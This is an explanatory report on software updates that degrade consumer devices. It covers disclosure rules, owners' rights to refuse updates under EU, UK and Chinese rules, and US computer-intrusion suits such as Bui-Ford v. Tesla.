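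The FTC could have had a good case against Apple's February note under this test. The note mentioned power management but omitted the slowdown, which mattered to anyone choosing between a new battery and a new phone. The FTC would still have had to argue that the omission was material and that reasonable owners were likely to misunderstand. An EU authority using point 23d doesn't have to make either argument, but the rule applies only to updates with a negative effect. The American standard is broader and can also cover misleading promises about how long a product will work.

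The FTC can also act against a practice as unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. iPhone owners had a strong argument that they could not avoid the harm, since they didn't know about the slowdown before updating and could not reinstall the old software afterwards. Apple could have cited fewer shutdowns as a benefit, but it could have provided that benefit and still told owners about the slowdown.

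In September and October 2024, FTC staff checked for a simpler kind of notice: how long a product will receive software support. They looked for this information for 184 connected products in 64 categories, from light bulbs and toothbrushes to smartphones and blood glucose monitors. For each product, they spent up to three minutes on the manufacturer's product page and up to three minutes on Google.

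| Where staff looked | Found a support period or end date | Found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's product page | 21 products (11.4%) | 163 products (88.6%) |
| Google search | 60 products (32.6%) | 124 products (67.4%) |
| Either | 64 products (34.8%) | 120 products (65.2%) |

Even some of the 21 pages with an answer were vague, using phrases such as "lifetime technical support" or "continuous software updates". Two offered "lifetime" support although another page on the manufacturer's website gave an end date, and one of those two products had stopped receiving security updates in 2021. For another device, Google's AI summary gave staff an update period of three to six months, but that figure came from a passage about the device's battery life.

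Staff picked the products mainly from lists of tested and recommended devices, and excluded cars, laptops and tablets, so the percentages don't describe the whole market. Staff were also more likely to miss the information because they limited their search time and chose not to open manuals or warranties, though most shoppers would look no harder. For 30 products, the information was on the manufacturer's website but not on the product page, where the manufacturer could add it at almost no cost.

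FTC staff suggested that, depending on the facts, silence about support might break the rules on deception or unfairness, or a separate law on written warranties for products costing more than $15. The survey did not create a duty to disclose.

### How many people read update notices

Many update notices give people little reason to read them. *RoseMatcher* (2022), a study of how user reviews influence app updates, reproduces one app's version history from 25 May to 6 July 2022. All six releases shown have the same sentence about fixing crashes and making features load faster. Notices for the McDonald's app repeated a similar message about bug fixes and performance improvements.

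Tamanna, Anwar and Stephens (2024), in *Security implications of user non-compliance behavior to software updates*, recruited 63 Windows users for a survey of their habits and analysed 48 sets of answers. Almost 60% of respondents barely read the information that came with an update. About 30% said they knew what changes updates would make, and only 9%, roughly four people, knew the reasons for them. Nearly 63% of the respondents had a master's degree or a doctorate, so the general public may well understand less.

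The researchers then tested whether better information would change people's plans. They asked how likely respondents were to update 13 programs, first with no extra information, then with the number of known vulnerabilities in each program, and finally with a score for the risk of not updating. Average willingness rose from 2.5 to 3.7 and then to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The delay people expected before updating fell from between two weeks and a month to about a week. These are large differences, but the same people answered all three versions and could probably guess which answer the researchers hoped for. The researchers also didn't check whether people updated as they said they would.

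The experiment measured how well a notice persuades people to install an update. A notice that lists only the dangers of waiting could do very well on that measure without disclosing a slowdown. The study shows that specific information can get people's attention, but not that it helps them weigh a security benefit against a lost function.

Research on privacy labels also suggests that people are more willing to act on a specific warning at the moment of decision than to look up general information. *PrivacyAssist* (2026) tested a tool that warns Android users when an app's behaviour doesn't match its stated data practices. Before trying it, only 9.6% of participants consistently read the data safety section, where developers describe what an app collects, and nearly 60% rarely or never looked at it. About 42% found the information unclear, and 13.5% found it clear. After using the tool,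 73% said they would cancel an installation if they received a warning, although they knew they were evaluating a warning tool.

Evidence about car owners has similar weaknesses. *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026) surveyed 100 adults recruited online. Each watched five videos and then answered questions, including whether they intended to read consent screens. Only 17% were using Android Automotive, Google's operating system for cars, at the time. Someone watching a video at home may intend to read a screen that they would dismiss when about to drive away.

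The iPhone case suggests that better notices can help even when few owners read them, because the information can reach owners indirectly. One Reddit post and some benchmark results exposed a slowdown that Apple had introduced 11 months earlier. If Apple had disclosed it in January, technology journalists could have reported it that week, and owners who never read release notes might have heard about it before buying a new phone.

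Better notice could also make some people refuse a security fix. But Tamanna and colleagues cite earlier research in which unexpected interface changes and forced restarts made people less willing to install later updates. A manufacturer that conceals an update's bad effect may get more people to install it, but fewer may install the next one.

### Rewriting the iPhone release note

Apple's February 2017 note mentioned bug fixes, better security and improved power management to prevent unexpected shutdowns. A more useful version might have read:

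> **This update may slow down your iPhone if its battery is worn.** Apps may take longer to open and scrolling may be less smooth. At busy moments, the processor may run up to [X]% slower. The speaker may be quieter and the camera flash may not work. Calls, photo quality and GPS will stay the same. Worn batteries can't always supply enough power, which makes some iPhones switch off without warning. Among affected phones, this update has reduced these shutdowns by more than 80% on the iPhone 6s and more than 70% on the iPhone 6. You can't turn the slowdown off or go back to the previous version of iOS. A new battery will restore full speed and costs $79 if your phone is out of warranty. The update also fixes security flaws.

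The first sentence contains the warning because many people will read no further. Apple set the performance limits, so it could have supplied the missing percentage. The other facts come from what Apple later told customers and the Italian authority, so it could have written most of this note without new research.

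## When an owner can refuse an update, and what refusal costs

An owner who reads a clear release note may decide to keep the old software. The owner can really refuse the update only if they can keep declining it while the device works as it did before, missing only the update itself.

Many options that look like refusal don't let an owner reject an update for good. A "Remind me later" button only defers the update, and so does leaving an Android phone on to avoid the restart. Owners of older iPhones could keep declining, but Apple kept prompting them, and if they tapped "Install" even once, they could not undo it.

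Other companies let owners refuse an update permanently but take something away in return. Every refusal has some drawback, such as remaining exposed to a flaw that the update would have fixed. But when an owner loses an unrelated service for skipping an update, that loss is a penalty the manufacturer chose to impose.

### What Sony, General Motors and Amazon attached to refusal

When Sony launched the PlayStation 3 in 2006, owners could install a second operating system, usually Linux, through a menu option called "Install Other OS". Sony left the option out of the slimmer model it released in September 2009. In January 2010, the hacker George Hotz announced that he had found a way past the console's protections, starting from Linux on an older model. On 28 March, Sony announced that version 3.21 of the console's software, due on 1 April, would remove the option from the machines that still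 had it, citing security concerns.

Owners could refuse version 3.21 and keep Linux, but they could then no longer sign in to the PlayStation Network, so they lost online play and chat. They also couldn't play new games or Blu-ray films that required version 3.21 or later, or watch copy-protected video from a home media server. They had bought a console that could run Linux and play games online, but from 1 April they had to choose between the two. Sony was open about this, so a rule against concealing an update's harmful effects, such as the one in Directive 2024/825, would not have helped them.

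What owners lost by refusing the update varied, and it grew as more games required newer software. The US Air Force lost little. Its researchers were building a supercomputer from more than 1,700 PlayStation 3s that didn't need Sony's network, so they could keep the old software. Their problem was replacing consoles that broke, because new ones came without the option to install another operating system.

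Sony had a reasonable interest in keeping modified consoles out of online games, where they could be used to cheat, but it shut out everyone who kept Linux, including people who had modified nothing. Hotz's method required opening the console and tampering with its hardware, so it threatened Sony's copy protection more than it threatened the owner. American owners sued within weeks, and Sony settled for $3.75 million in 2018.

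General Motors gives owners 45 days to install an over-the-air update, and those who miss the deadline put their warranty cover at risk. Such a condition is harsher when the missed update has little to do with the damage. A carmaker that rejects a claim for a battery fault the update would have prevented is treating the owner like someone who never changed the oil. Rejecting a claim for an unrelated fault, such as a broken window motor, would punish the owner for refusing the update.

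Even a narrow version of the condition causes trouble when one package combines a battery fix with an unwanted new screen layout. A deadline also limits how long cautious owners can wait for others to find faults. Forty-five days is enough for an obvious defect to surface, but outsiders took 11 months to trace the iPhone slowdown to an update.

In 2025, Amazon removed a setting that let some Echo owners refuse to send the company recordings of their voices. The setting, called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", worked on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, which could process spoken commands on the device. It was available to owners in the United States who used Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in English. In mid-March, Amazon e-mailed the people who used the setting to announce that it would end on 28 March. The company explained that it was adding generative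 AI features to Alexa that relied on Amazon's computers.

Those owners had about two weeks' notice and no way to decline. Amazon moved them to a setting that sends each recording to the company, which deletes it after processing the command. That setting also disables Voice ID, which recognises who is speaking. Owners could avoid sending Amazon their recordings only if they stopped talking to the speaker. Sony's customers could at least keep a console that worked offline, but an Echo does very little without Amazon's servers.

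### A rule against penalising refusal

The strongest protection for people who refuse comes from the European Union's ecodesign rules, which set energy-use limits and other environmental requirements that products must meet before sale. Regulators worried that a manufacturer could pass the energy test and then send out an update that made the product use more power.

Article 6 (*Circumvention and software updates*) of a 2019 EU regulation covers televisions, monitors and other electronic displays. An update may not worsen a display's energy consumption or any other figure the manufacturer has declared, measured with the original test standard, unless the user explicitly consents beforehand. The article also requires that "[n]o performance change shall occur as result of rejecting the update."

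Suppose a manufacturer declares that a television uses 80 watts and later develops an update that makes the picture brighter but raises consumption to 95 watts. The manufacturer must ask each owner before installing the update. If the owner declines, the television must keep working as before at 80 watts. The manufacturer can't dim the picture or slow the menus to change the owner's mind. If 95 watts exceeds the legal limit that applied when the manufacturer declared the television compliant, the update is unlawful even with the owner's consent.

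Consent to an update has value only if the manufacturer isn't allowed to punish refusal. A manufacturer with that power can get nearly everyone to agree, as Sony could, by making refusal worse. Without it, the manufacturer has to offer an update that people want or at least don't mind.

*Circumvention*, the equivalent article for household dishwashers, applies the same two rules to energy and water use but has no separate ban on updates that break the legal limits. In the UK, Regulation 26 of *The Ecodesign for Energy-Related Products and Energy Information Regulations 2021* also requires the owner's explicit consent before an update worsens a product's declared figures, and forbids any change in performance because the owner rejected an update.

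These rules protect only what the manufacturer declared and a laboratory can measure. A television that loses a streaming app or gains advertisements on its home screen may use as much power as before, in which case its maker doesn't need consent under this rule. It's also unclear whether "performance" includes online services. If a television's app store stops accepting the old software, an owner who refused the update can no longer use the store, but the manufacturer could argue that the television itself performs as before.

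### The wider ecodesign regulation and the gap for phones

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1781* (2024), the framework replacing the older ecodesign law, extends the idea to far more products. Under Article 40(5), an update may not worsen a product's regulated characteristics, or its "functional performance from the perspective of the user", beyond set margins unless the customer explicitly consents first. "Customer" includes businesses and people who hire a product. Article 40(5) also protects refusal more broadly, because it forbids any change after someone rejects an update, while the display rule forbids only a change in performance.

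Read literally, that rule would have caused Sony difficulty if it had covered the console, because owners who rejected version 3.21 lost access to the network. Sony could have replied that the console itself was unchanged and only its access to Sony's servers had changed. The regulation doesn't settle that argument. Sony also might not have needed consent, because under Article 40(5) functional performance is measured with the test method used to show that the product complies, and an energy test is unlikely to check whether a console can run Linux.

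The new rule also depends on separate measures called delegated acts, in which the Commission sets the requirements for each group of products, including the acceptable margins. Companies normally get at least 18 months to comply with a delegated act after it enters into force. In the meantime, Article 79(2) applies Article 40 to products that the Commission regulated under the old law, but Article 40(5) defines its margins and characteristics by reference to delegated acts, which those products don't yet have.

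This matters most for phones. Article 6 of the European Commission's draft *Commission Regulation … laying down ecodesign requirements for smartphones* (2023) prohibited cheating in tests but left out the display rule's clause on updates and refusal. The final regulation, 2023/1670, also omitted the clause. Article 6 did ban phones designed to get worse within a short period after first use, which could cover deterioration planned from the start but hardly deterioration that the manufacturer decides on three years later.

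In December 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2025/2006* (2025) deleted Article 6 on the grounds that paragraphs 1 to 4 of Article 40 in the newer framework already covered phones. It didn't mention paragraph 5, which covers updates. A phone owner can argue that Article 79(2) applies all of Article 40, including paragraph 5. A manufacturer can answer that the Commission listed the paragraphs it had in mind and that paragraph 5 can't work without a delegated act. The wording of Article 79(2) better supports the owner's argument, but the manufacturer is right that nobody has set the margins.

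Until a court or the Commission resolves this, phone owners can rely more safely on the duty to restore performance that a functionality update has harmed. But that duty applies only after the damage, and no clause protects owners who refuse an update. A phone maker could therefore offer a choice between a slower phone and the loss of some service, and an owner who accepted the slower phone would have given up the claim to have it fixed. The Commission must review the phone rules by 20 September 2027 and consider requirements for functionality updates as part of that review, so it could close the gap then.

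Even Article 40(5) might not have stopped Apple from slowing down its phones. The phone regulation's requirements cover things such as surviving falls, resisting scratches and keeping battery capacity over hundreds of charges, and a phone could pass tests like those and still take longer to open its apps.

### How the Cyber Resilience Act handles refusal

Unlike the ecodesign rules, which start from the owner's consent, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes automatic installation of security updates the default. These updates must install "within an appropriate timeframe", and the product must notify users of available updates and let them postpone installation temporarily. Its instructions must explain how to turn off automatic installation.

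Installing updates by default makes sense for security, because most people never make a choice and an outdated camera or router can harm others. Manufacturers don't have to provide automatic updates for components that go into other products, or where users wouldn't reasonably expect them. The act's preamble cites industrial systems, where an update at the wrong moment could interrupt operations.

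The opt-out gives owners an explicit right to switch off security updates, which they usually have most reason to accept, but no equivalent right to refuse functionality updates, which cause most of the disputes. Manufacturers must supply security fixes separately from functionality updates where technically feasible, which protects owners indirectly.

The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), which Commission staff wrote and which don't represent its official position, give three examples of how separation should work:

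- A smart home device has a flaw in the way it checks security certificates. The manufacturer can fix that routine alone, so it should send the fix by itself.
- A program for reading PDF files has a flaw in an outdated component. The safer replacement is stricter and rejects some files that used to open. The manufacturer can't separate the fix from the change in function, so it may send them together.
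- Users can reach the same feature of a product in several ways, such as through a website or an app, and one of these has a flaw. The manufacturer may decide to disable it, in which case removing the function *is* the security update.

The third example is close to what Sony did when it removed the option to install Linux, which Hotz's method started from. The FAQ's users, unlike Sony's customers, can still reach the feature by another route. But a manufacturer that wants to remove a function can point to a flaw in it, and the owner will have trouble showing that a narrower repair was possible. Under the act, the owner could still keep the function and its flaw by switching off automatic installation.

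An owner who refuses a major new version, perhaps to avoid a redesigned interface, may also stop getting security fixes. Once a manufacturer has released a substantially modified version of its software, it may fix vulnerabilities in the latest version only, provided that users can move to it free of charge and without paying for new hardware or other changes to their setup. The separation rule helps this owner with each small update but not with a major new version. If the device can't run the latest version, the manufacturer must keep securing the newest version the device can run.

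The danger of staying behind increases for another reason. Once a fix is available, the manufacturer must normally publish a description of the flaw and its severity, although it may wait until users have had a chance to install the fix if early publication would be too risky. Defenders need that information, but attackers can read it too. The Commission staff's FAQs add that the manufacturer isn't responsible under the act when a user opts out and so misses an update. (Who pays if an unrepaired defect then hurts someone is a separate question, which matters most in vehicle recalls.)

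The act can conflict with the ecodesign rules. If a security fix makes a television use more energy than its maker declared, the act favours installing it automatically, but the display rule requires explicit consent first. A manufacturer can comply with both by leaving automatic updates on and asking for consent to that one. The ecodesign regulation for phones also differs from the act, because it allows a single update to combine security fixes and new functions. It doesn't require this, so phone makers can follow the act's stricter rule and separate them.

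### When the act applies, and to which devices

The update requirements take effect on 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, including those in products already on sale. That duty doesn't give owners any control over updates. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the Commission's guidance on the act isn't binding and changed none of the dates.

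A device placed on the market before December 2027 comes under the update requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, a product developed before the deadline still has to comply if it reaches the market afterwards. Two identical speakers could therefore come under different rules because one reached the market a month later.

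An update can itself be a substantial modification if it changes the product's intended purpose, significantly alters its cybersecurity risks or affects its compliance with the act's essential requirements. An ordinary bug fix usually wouldn't qualify, but an update that let a simple speaker unlock the front door probably would. Orrick reports, however, that even a substantial modification doesn't oblige the manufacturer to make the whole of an older product comply. Someone who buys a speaker in 2026 may therefore never get the full opt-out.

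Companies that break the essential requirements risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions. Both are serious threats to a company that hides the option to turn off updates, but neither reverses an update already installed on the device of an owner who couldn't find that option.

The act excludes medical devices and products covered by Regulation 2019/2144, which sets the EU's safety requirements for cars, vans, buses, lorries and their trailers. Car owners therefore can't rely on the act's opt-out, its right to postpone or its separation of security fixes from new functions. The newer ecodesign framework is little help either, because it doesn't apply to aspects of a vehicle that the EU's vehicle laws already regulate.

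### Consent under the ePrivacy Directive

An older law appears to require consent for a much wider range of updates. Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, adopted in 2002 and strengthened in 2009, is best known for website cookie banners. It requires anyone who stores information on a user's device, or accesses information already there, to first give the user clear and comprehensive information and get their consent. The exceptions are storage or access that is necessary to transmit a communication or strictly necessary for an online service the user explicitly requested.

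Installing an update stores information on a device, which generally requires the user's consent under Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive. The article applies whether or not the update worsens performance, and it makes no exception for software that the manufacturer considers an improvement. The EU's data-protection authorities have treated a connected car as a user's device under this article, so the directive may cover vehicles that the Cyber Resilience Act excludes.

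Consent under the directive has to meet the standard of the GDPR, the EU's main data-protection law, which requires people to give it freely. Under the GDPR's preamble, consent isn't free if someone can't refuse without detriment. Sony's offer would have had trouble meeting that standard. A manufacturer could try to avoid the problem by arguing that an update is strictly necessary for the service the owner asked for. That argument is plausible when an old app can no longer communicate with a server, but much less so when the update adds advertisements.

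A strict consent rule for security updates would leave inattentive people's devices unprotected. In 2017, during work on a regulation to replace the directive, the Article 29 Working Party proposed allowing such updates without consent if they were packaged separately and did not change functions or settings, if users were told before each one, and if users could turn off automatic installation.

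The off switch makes the Working Party's proposal an opt-out, like the one in the Cyber Resilience Act. The main difference is that the Working Party would have allowed no change in function without consent, while the act accepts one when separation isn't technically feasible. The PDF reader that starts rejecting old files could update automatically under the act but would have needed consent under the proposal.

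That proposal never became law. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the replacement regulation, which left the old directive in place without a specific exception for security updates. The directive's wording has therefore given European owners a broad right to refuse updates for years, but authorities have used the article mainly against cookies and other tracking, and manufacturers have kept installing updates by default. An owner who relied on the article against a phone or car maker would have a reasonable argument but very little precedent to support it.

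### What drivers are told, and what they are asked

Car owners have stronger rights to be informed about updates than to refuse them. The EU has applied UN Regulation No. 156 to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Under the regulation, the carmaker must give advance notice of an update and be able to provide any instructions that help the user carry it out safely. Afterwards, the user must be able to find out whether the update succeeded, what it changed and whether the manual has changed too.

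Other parts of the regulation protect people during installation. The car must have enough power to finish the update and to recover if it fails. After a failed or interrupted update, it must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. If installing the update while the car is moving could be dangerous, the carmaker must ensure that nobody can drive it during installation. These rules don't require the carmaker to ask whether the owner wants the update. The previous version is there in case the installation fails, like the spare slot on an Android phone.

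The regulation doesn't forbid carmakers from asking drivers before installing an update, and many show a prompt, if only because the car can't be used during installation. If a driver keeps dismissing the prompt, what happens next depends on the company's policy. The company could leave the old software in place, show the prompt again, set a deadline as General Motors does, or install the update anyway.

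China's mandatory standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, resembles the UN regulation in many respects, but it also requires the user to confirm an over-the-air update before the car runs it. People inside must still be able to unlock the doors while the update is running. The standard has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and will extend to types approved earlier from 2028.

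A driver in China can refuse an update by not confirming it, while a driver in Europe can do so only if the carmaker allows it. Requiring confirmation alone is weaker than the ecodesign rule for televisions, since Sony's customers also confirmed their update. Drivers also need protection from carmakers that respond to a refusal by switching off navigation or cutting back the warranty.

### Who may refuse what

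| Rule | Devices | What the owner may refuse | Protection against a penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display and dishwasher ecodesign rules (EU) and the 2021 regulations (UK) | Displays, dishwashers and some other appliances | Updates that worsen energy use or other declared figures | Yes: performance may not change because of the refusal |
| Regulation 2024/1781, Article 40(5) (EU) | Products with a delegated act; unclear for phones | Updates that worsen regulated characteristics or functional performance beyond set margins | Yes: nothing may change because of the refusal |
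| Regulation 2023/1670 (EU) | Phones and tablets | Nothing, but the maker must restore performance lost to a functionality update unless the user consented to the loss | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU), from 11 December 2027 | Most connected products, but not cars or medical devices | Automatic security updates, through an opt-out; new functions where the maker can separate them | Limited: owners who stay on an old major version may lose security fixes |
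| ePrivacy Directive (EU) | Phones, computers, home devices and probably cars | On paper, any update not strictly necessary for a service the user requested | Consent must be free, but authorities have rarely tested this on updates |
| UN Regulation No. 156 (EU and other countries) | Cars and other road vehicles | Nothing; the user has a right to information | None |
| GB 44496-2024 (China) | Cars and other road vehicles | Over-the-air updates, by not confirming them | None in the confirmation step itself |

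## When an unwanted update counts as computer intrusion in US courts

Americans who have lost something because of an update have often sued the manufacturer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which the Kindle plaintiffs also cited. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute against hacking, and the usual case involves an outsider breaking into a computer. When the dispute is over an update, the alleged intruder is the company that made the device, and the owner may have tapped "Install". *Stretched Beyond the Breaking Point*, a post on the blog of MTLR, a Michigan law review, objected that the suits over slowed iPhones turned the typical case "on its head".

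Most rulings in these cases are on a manufacturer's motion to dismiss. At that stage, the judge assumes the owners' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. An owner who defeats the motion may continue the suit but hasn't yet proved anything.

### Access and damage

Owners have relied mainly on section 1030(a)(5) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Subsection (A) applies to someone who knowingly sends a program, code or command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Subsections (B) and (C) apply to someone who intentionally *accesses* a computer without authorisation and thereby causes damage. Subsection (B) also requires recklessness about the damage, while (C) also requires a financial loss.

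The difference matters when an owner agreed to an update without knowing what it would do. Suppose someone installs an update described as "bug fixes" and it makes their phone much slower. They gave the manufacturer access, so a claim of unauthorised access will probably fail. But they never agreed to the slowdown, so they can still claim unauthorised damage under subsection (A).

In 2014 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected a computer intrusion claim over Sony's removal of Linux from the PlayStation 3. It held that owners who had voluntarily installed the update could not plead unauthorised access, although it revived some of their consumer claims. The decision was unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts, but they still cite it.

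A federal court in California applied both rules in the iPhone slowdown litigation in 2018. Owners had chosen to install Apple's updates, which counted heavily against their access claim. But they had not authorized the damage, because Apple had not told them about the slowdown.

Apple later argued in another case that anyone who voluntarily installs an update has authorised its effects. Judge Pitts (2024), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, replied that, on this reading, nobody who voluntarily downloaded malware with hidden code could sue under the CFAA. This is a strong answer because attackers often trick people into installing malware themselves.

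Even so, the damage theory doesn't cover every bad update. The CFAA bars suits over the negligent design of hardware, software or firmware, so owners can't sue over a careless bug alone. They must also meet a financial threshold, and in at least one major case, more claims failed on that threshold than on consent.

### Who clicked and who paid in Bui-Ford v. Tesla

In May 2023, owners of Tesla's Model S and Model X cars sued over updates that they said had drained or disabled their batteries. The complaint alleged that updates had cut some cars' range by at least 20% without warning. Owners estimated that they would have to pay a third party $500 to $750 to reverse an update, or up to $15,000 for a new battery (Mollman, 2023, *Tesla owners ‘uniquely at the mercy’ of carmaker*).

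David Bui-Ford, the first named plaintiff, had bought a used 2013 Model S. He alleged that five days after he received notice of an update, the car's range fell from 270 miles to 80. A month later, he paid a repair shop $500 for a "software reset", which restored the range.

Tesla (2023) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that every owner had agreed to the updates. It pointed to a screenshot in the owners' own complaint that showed a prompt to install an update, with the options "Yes" and "No". Tesla also argued that it had no plausible reason to harm batteries it had guaranteed for years.

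The owners amended their complaint and added plaintiffs who alleged that Tesla had never asked them. Judge Jon Tigar of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the amended complaint in *Order on Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). One plaintiff had withdrawn, which left 13. Tigar dismissed the claims of one of them, Sun Cao, because she had given no details of what happened to her.

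The other 12 adequately pleaded unauthorised damage under subsection (A), whether or not they had clicked to install. They alleged that the updates limited the batteries' maximum voltage and usable capacity, and that Tesla knew this from its own testing and from owners' posts online. They also alleged that Tesla could profit by selling repairs, new batteries or new cars. Tesla did not warn owners about the batteries when it asked for their consent. Tigar didn't require the owners to explain the technical fault in detail, because Tesla might hold that information.

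Tigar accepted the access theory for eight owners whose complaint he read as alleging that Tesla had installed updates without asking. He rejected it for Bui-Ford, William Walker, Theodore Smith and Lucas Butler because he concluded that they had installed theirs voluntarily. These four argued that Tesla had obtained their consent by withholding the truth about the batteries. Tigar thought they needed to allege a deception closer to a false identity or a false description of the update.

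Tigar treated two owners who described similar prompts differently. Chanrithy Meas said he could delay an update but not reject it, and that notifications continued until he chose a time. Tigar gave him the benefit of the doubt and treated him as someone Tesla had never asked. Smith said he couldn't decline updates outright. Tigar inferred that the prompt would have kept returning until Smith gave in, but still classed his installation as voluntary. An owner who could delay an update but not refuse it may therefore lose the access claim.

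### How the $5,000 rule removed most claims

To sue under the CFAA, the owners also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. The statute defines loss as costs such as those of investigating the damage, restoring the computer to its earlier condition or dealing with an interruption in service. Tigar held that the lost value of a battery did not count by itself.

Only Smith, Allyson Bomhof, Victor Manuel and Andrew Bucklin had paid for new batteries. The other eight owners who had pleaded unauthorised damage lost their CFAA claims because they had not repaired or replaced their batteries. Including Cao, nine of the 13 plaintiffs lost their CFAA claims, five of whom had access claims that Tigar would otherwise have allowed.

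The rule disadvantages owners who can't afford a repair. According to Tesla's summary of Butler's original complaint, he alleged that his car would not turn on when he tried it the day after he received notice of an update, and that a Tesla showroom quoted him $20,798 for a new battery. He had no loss under the CFAA because he had not paid, but he could have met the threshold if he had borrowed the money and bought the battery.

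Tigar's treatment of Bui-Ford is harder to explain. The $500 Bui-Ford paid to reset the car's software looks like a cost of restoring a computer to its earlier condition, but Tigar did not discuss it and listed Bui-Ford among the owners who had not repaired their batteries. The payment was too small to meet the threshold alone, though it might have helped if owners could add their costs together.

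The cases differ on how far they can. Tesla argued that owners could combine only losses from the same act, citing an earlier decision about HP printers, *So v. HP*. Tigar rejected that limit because the Ninth Circuit had ruled in 2004 that several intrusions could contribute to one year's loss. In the case about malware, Pitts went further and said that the best reading of the statute would let owners combine losses across a whole proposed class. The lawyers in that case had imagined a million iPhones, each losing half a cent in value:

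1,000,000 × $0.005 = $5,000.

The owners' combined losses could reach the statutory minimum, but Judge Pitts still found the claim inadequate because the complaint gave no figures for the phones' lost value and did not identify a one-year period in which they lost it. Under Judge Tigar's approach, lost value would not count, no matter how many owners combined their losses.

### State computer-crime, trespass and unfair-competition claims

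California has its own computer-crime law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). Some of its provisions require access without permission, which Tigar took to mean getting past a technical barrier. The owners did not allege that Tesla had done so. Another provision covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and alters or damages its data or software without permission. Tigar allowed claims under that provision because Tesla had not told owners that the updates would degrade their batteries.

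The CDAFA has no $5,000 minimum, but Tigar otherwise applied the CFAA's loss requirement. As a result, the same four owners who had bought batteries kept their claims and the other nine lost theirs. Owners outside California could sue under the law because they alleged that Tesla had made some of the decisions at its engineering headquarters in Palo Alto.

Trespass to chattels, or interference with movable property, gave owners much broader protection. Under California law, they needed to allege that Tesla had intentionally interfered with their cars without authorisation and had impaired the condition, quality or value of the batteries, but they didn't need to have spent any money. Twelve of the 13 plaintiffs passed this test, as the table shows.

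| Plaintiffs | How Tigar treated the installation | New battery | CFAA claims left | California claims left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomhof, Manuel, Bucklin | Never asked | Yes | (A), (B) and (C) | Computer crime and trespass |
| Smith | Voluntary | Yes | (A) only | Computer crime and trespass |
| Damji, Meas, Rumann, Schaefer, Ward | Never asked | No | None | Trespass |
| Bui-Ford, Walker, Butler | Voluntary | No | None | Trespass |
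| Cao | No details given | No | None | None |

Tesla also argued that an update can't be a trespass in states that require physical contact with the property. Tigar dismissed the claims under Texas law, which he found clearly bars claims for digital trespass, but allowed those under the laws of Florida, Virginia, Michigan, Washington and Arizona.

The owners had less success under California's Unfair Competition Law, where they asked for an order stopping Tesla from updating cars without consent. Tigar refused because he considered money adequate compensation for damaged batteries, including any that Tesla might damage in future. This is hard to reconcile with his reading of the CFAA, under which most of these owners could not recover money for a weaker battery, although trespass did give them a possible route to compensation.

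Hagens Berman's *Judge Denies Tesla’s Motion to Dismiss* (2024), an account by the owners' lawyers, reported that eight of the ten claims could proceed. Because this figure counts legal claims rather than plaintiffs, it does not show that nine plaintiffs had lost their claims under the federal CFAA. The ruling was a partial victory for the owners, but a poor result for those who had relied on the CFAA without paying for a repair.

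### What the court decided in Fish v. Tesla

Tigar relied partly on *Fish v. Tesla*, a battery case that a different federal court in California decided in May 2022. The owners in *Fish* claimed at least $10,000 in damage, or half of a battery's value, but had not paid to repair anything. The court dismissed their CFAA claim.

*Computers on Wheels* (2023), a note by the law firm Seyfarth, presented *Fish* as a victory for the manufacturer. According to the note, the court found no qualifying loss, and no unauthorised access because Tesla already had unrestricted access to the cars' media control units and batteries. That made it "irrelevant" that Tesla had allegedly damaged them without consent. Tigar, by contrast, cited *Fish* as a case in which owners had successfully pleaded intentional damage without permission.

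Both accounts can be right because they concern different parts of the CFAA. The court's remark that consent to the damage was irrelevant makes sense for the access theory, which depends only on whether Tesla was allowed into the computer. Under subsection (A), the damage itself must be unauthorised, and Tigar read *Fish* as accepting the claim on that point. But owners need a qualifying loss under either theory, and without one the whole CFAA claim failed. Tigar's order cites *Fish* for both the adequate allegation of damage and the missing loss.

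The access ruling in *Fish* also fits *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court narrowly read a related phrase, "exceeds authorized access". The law firm Proskauer summarised the decision as meaning that a person violates that part of the CFAA by obtaining information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them. If a carmaker can already reach every part of a battery's software, no area is off limits to it, whatever its motives. The *Fish* court left an exception for a manufacturer that "blatantly misdescribed" an update.

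### Proving that the manufacturer intended the damage

Tigar was unusually willing to infer that a manufacturer had meant to cause harm. In 2022, another judge in the same district had dismissed *Crittenden v. Apple*, a similar case about slow iPhones, because the owners offered no facts showing that Apple had designed its updates to slow the phones. Negative online reviews were not enough. Six months after Tigar's ruling, Pitts set an even clearer standard in *Margolis v. Apple*, where he discussed malware.

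Nine iPhone 7 owners claimed in *Margolis* that iOS 15 had caused crashes, delays and poor battery life. They alleged that Apple had tested the software, knew it would make their phones worse and profited when people bought new ones. Judge Pitts accepted that Apple might have known about the damage, but held that subsection (A) required a "conscious desire" to cause it. He based this reading on the CFAA's legislative history and on its wording, which separates *knowingly* sending code from *intentionally* causing damage. Prosecutors can use the same provision, so a looser reading would also make more product decisions criminal.

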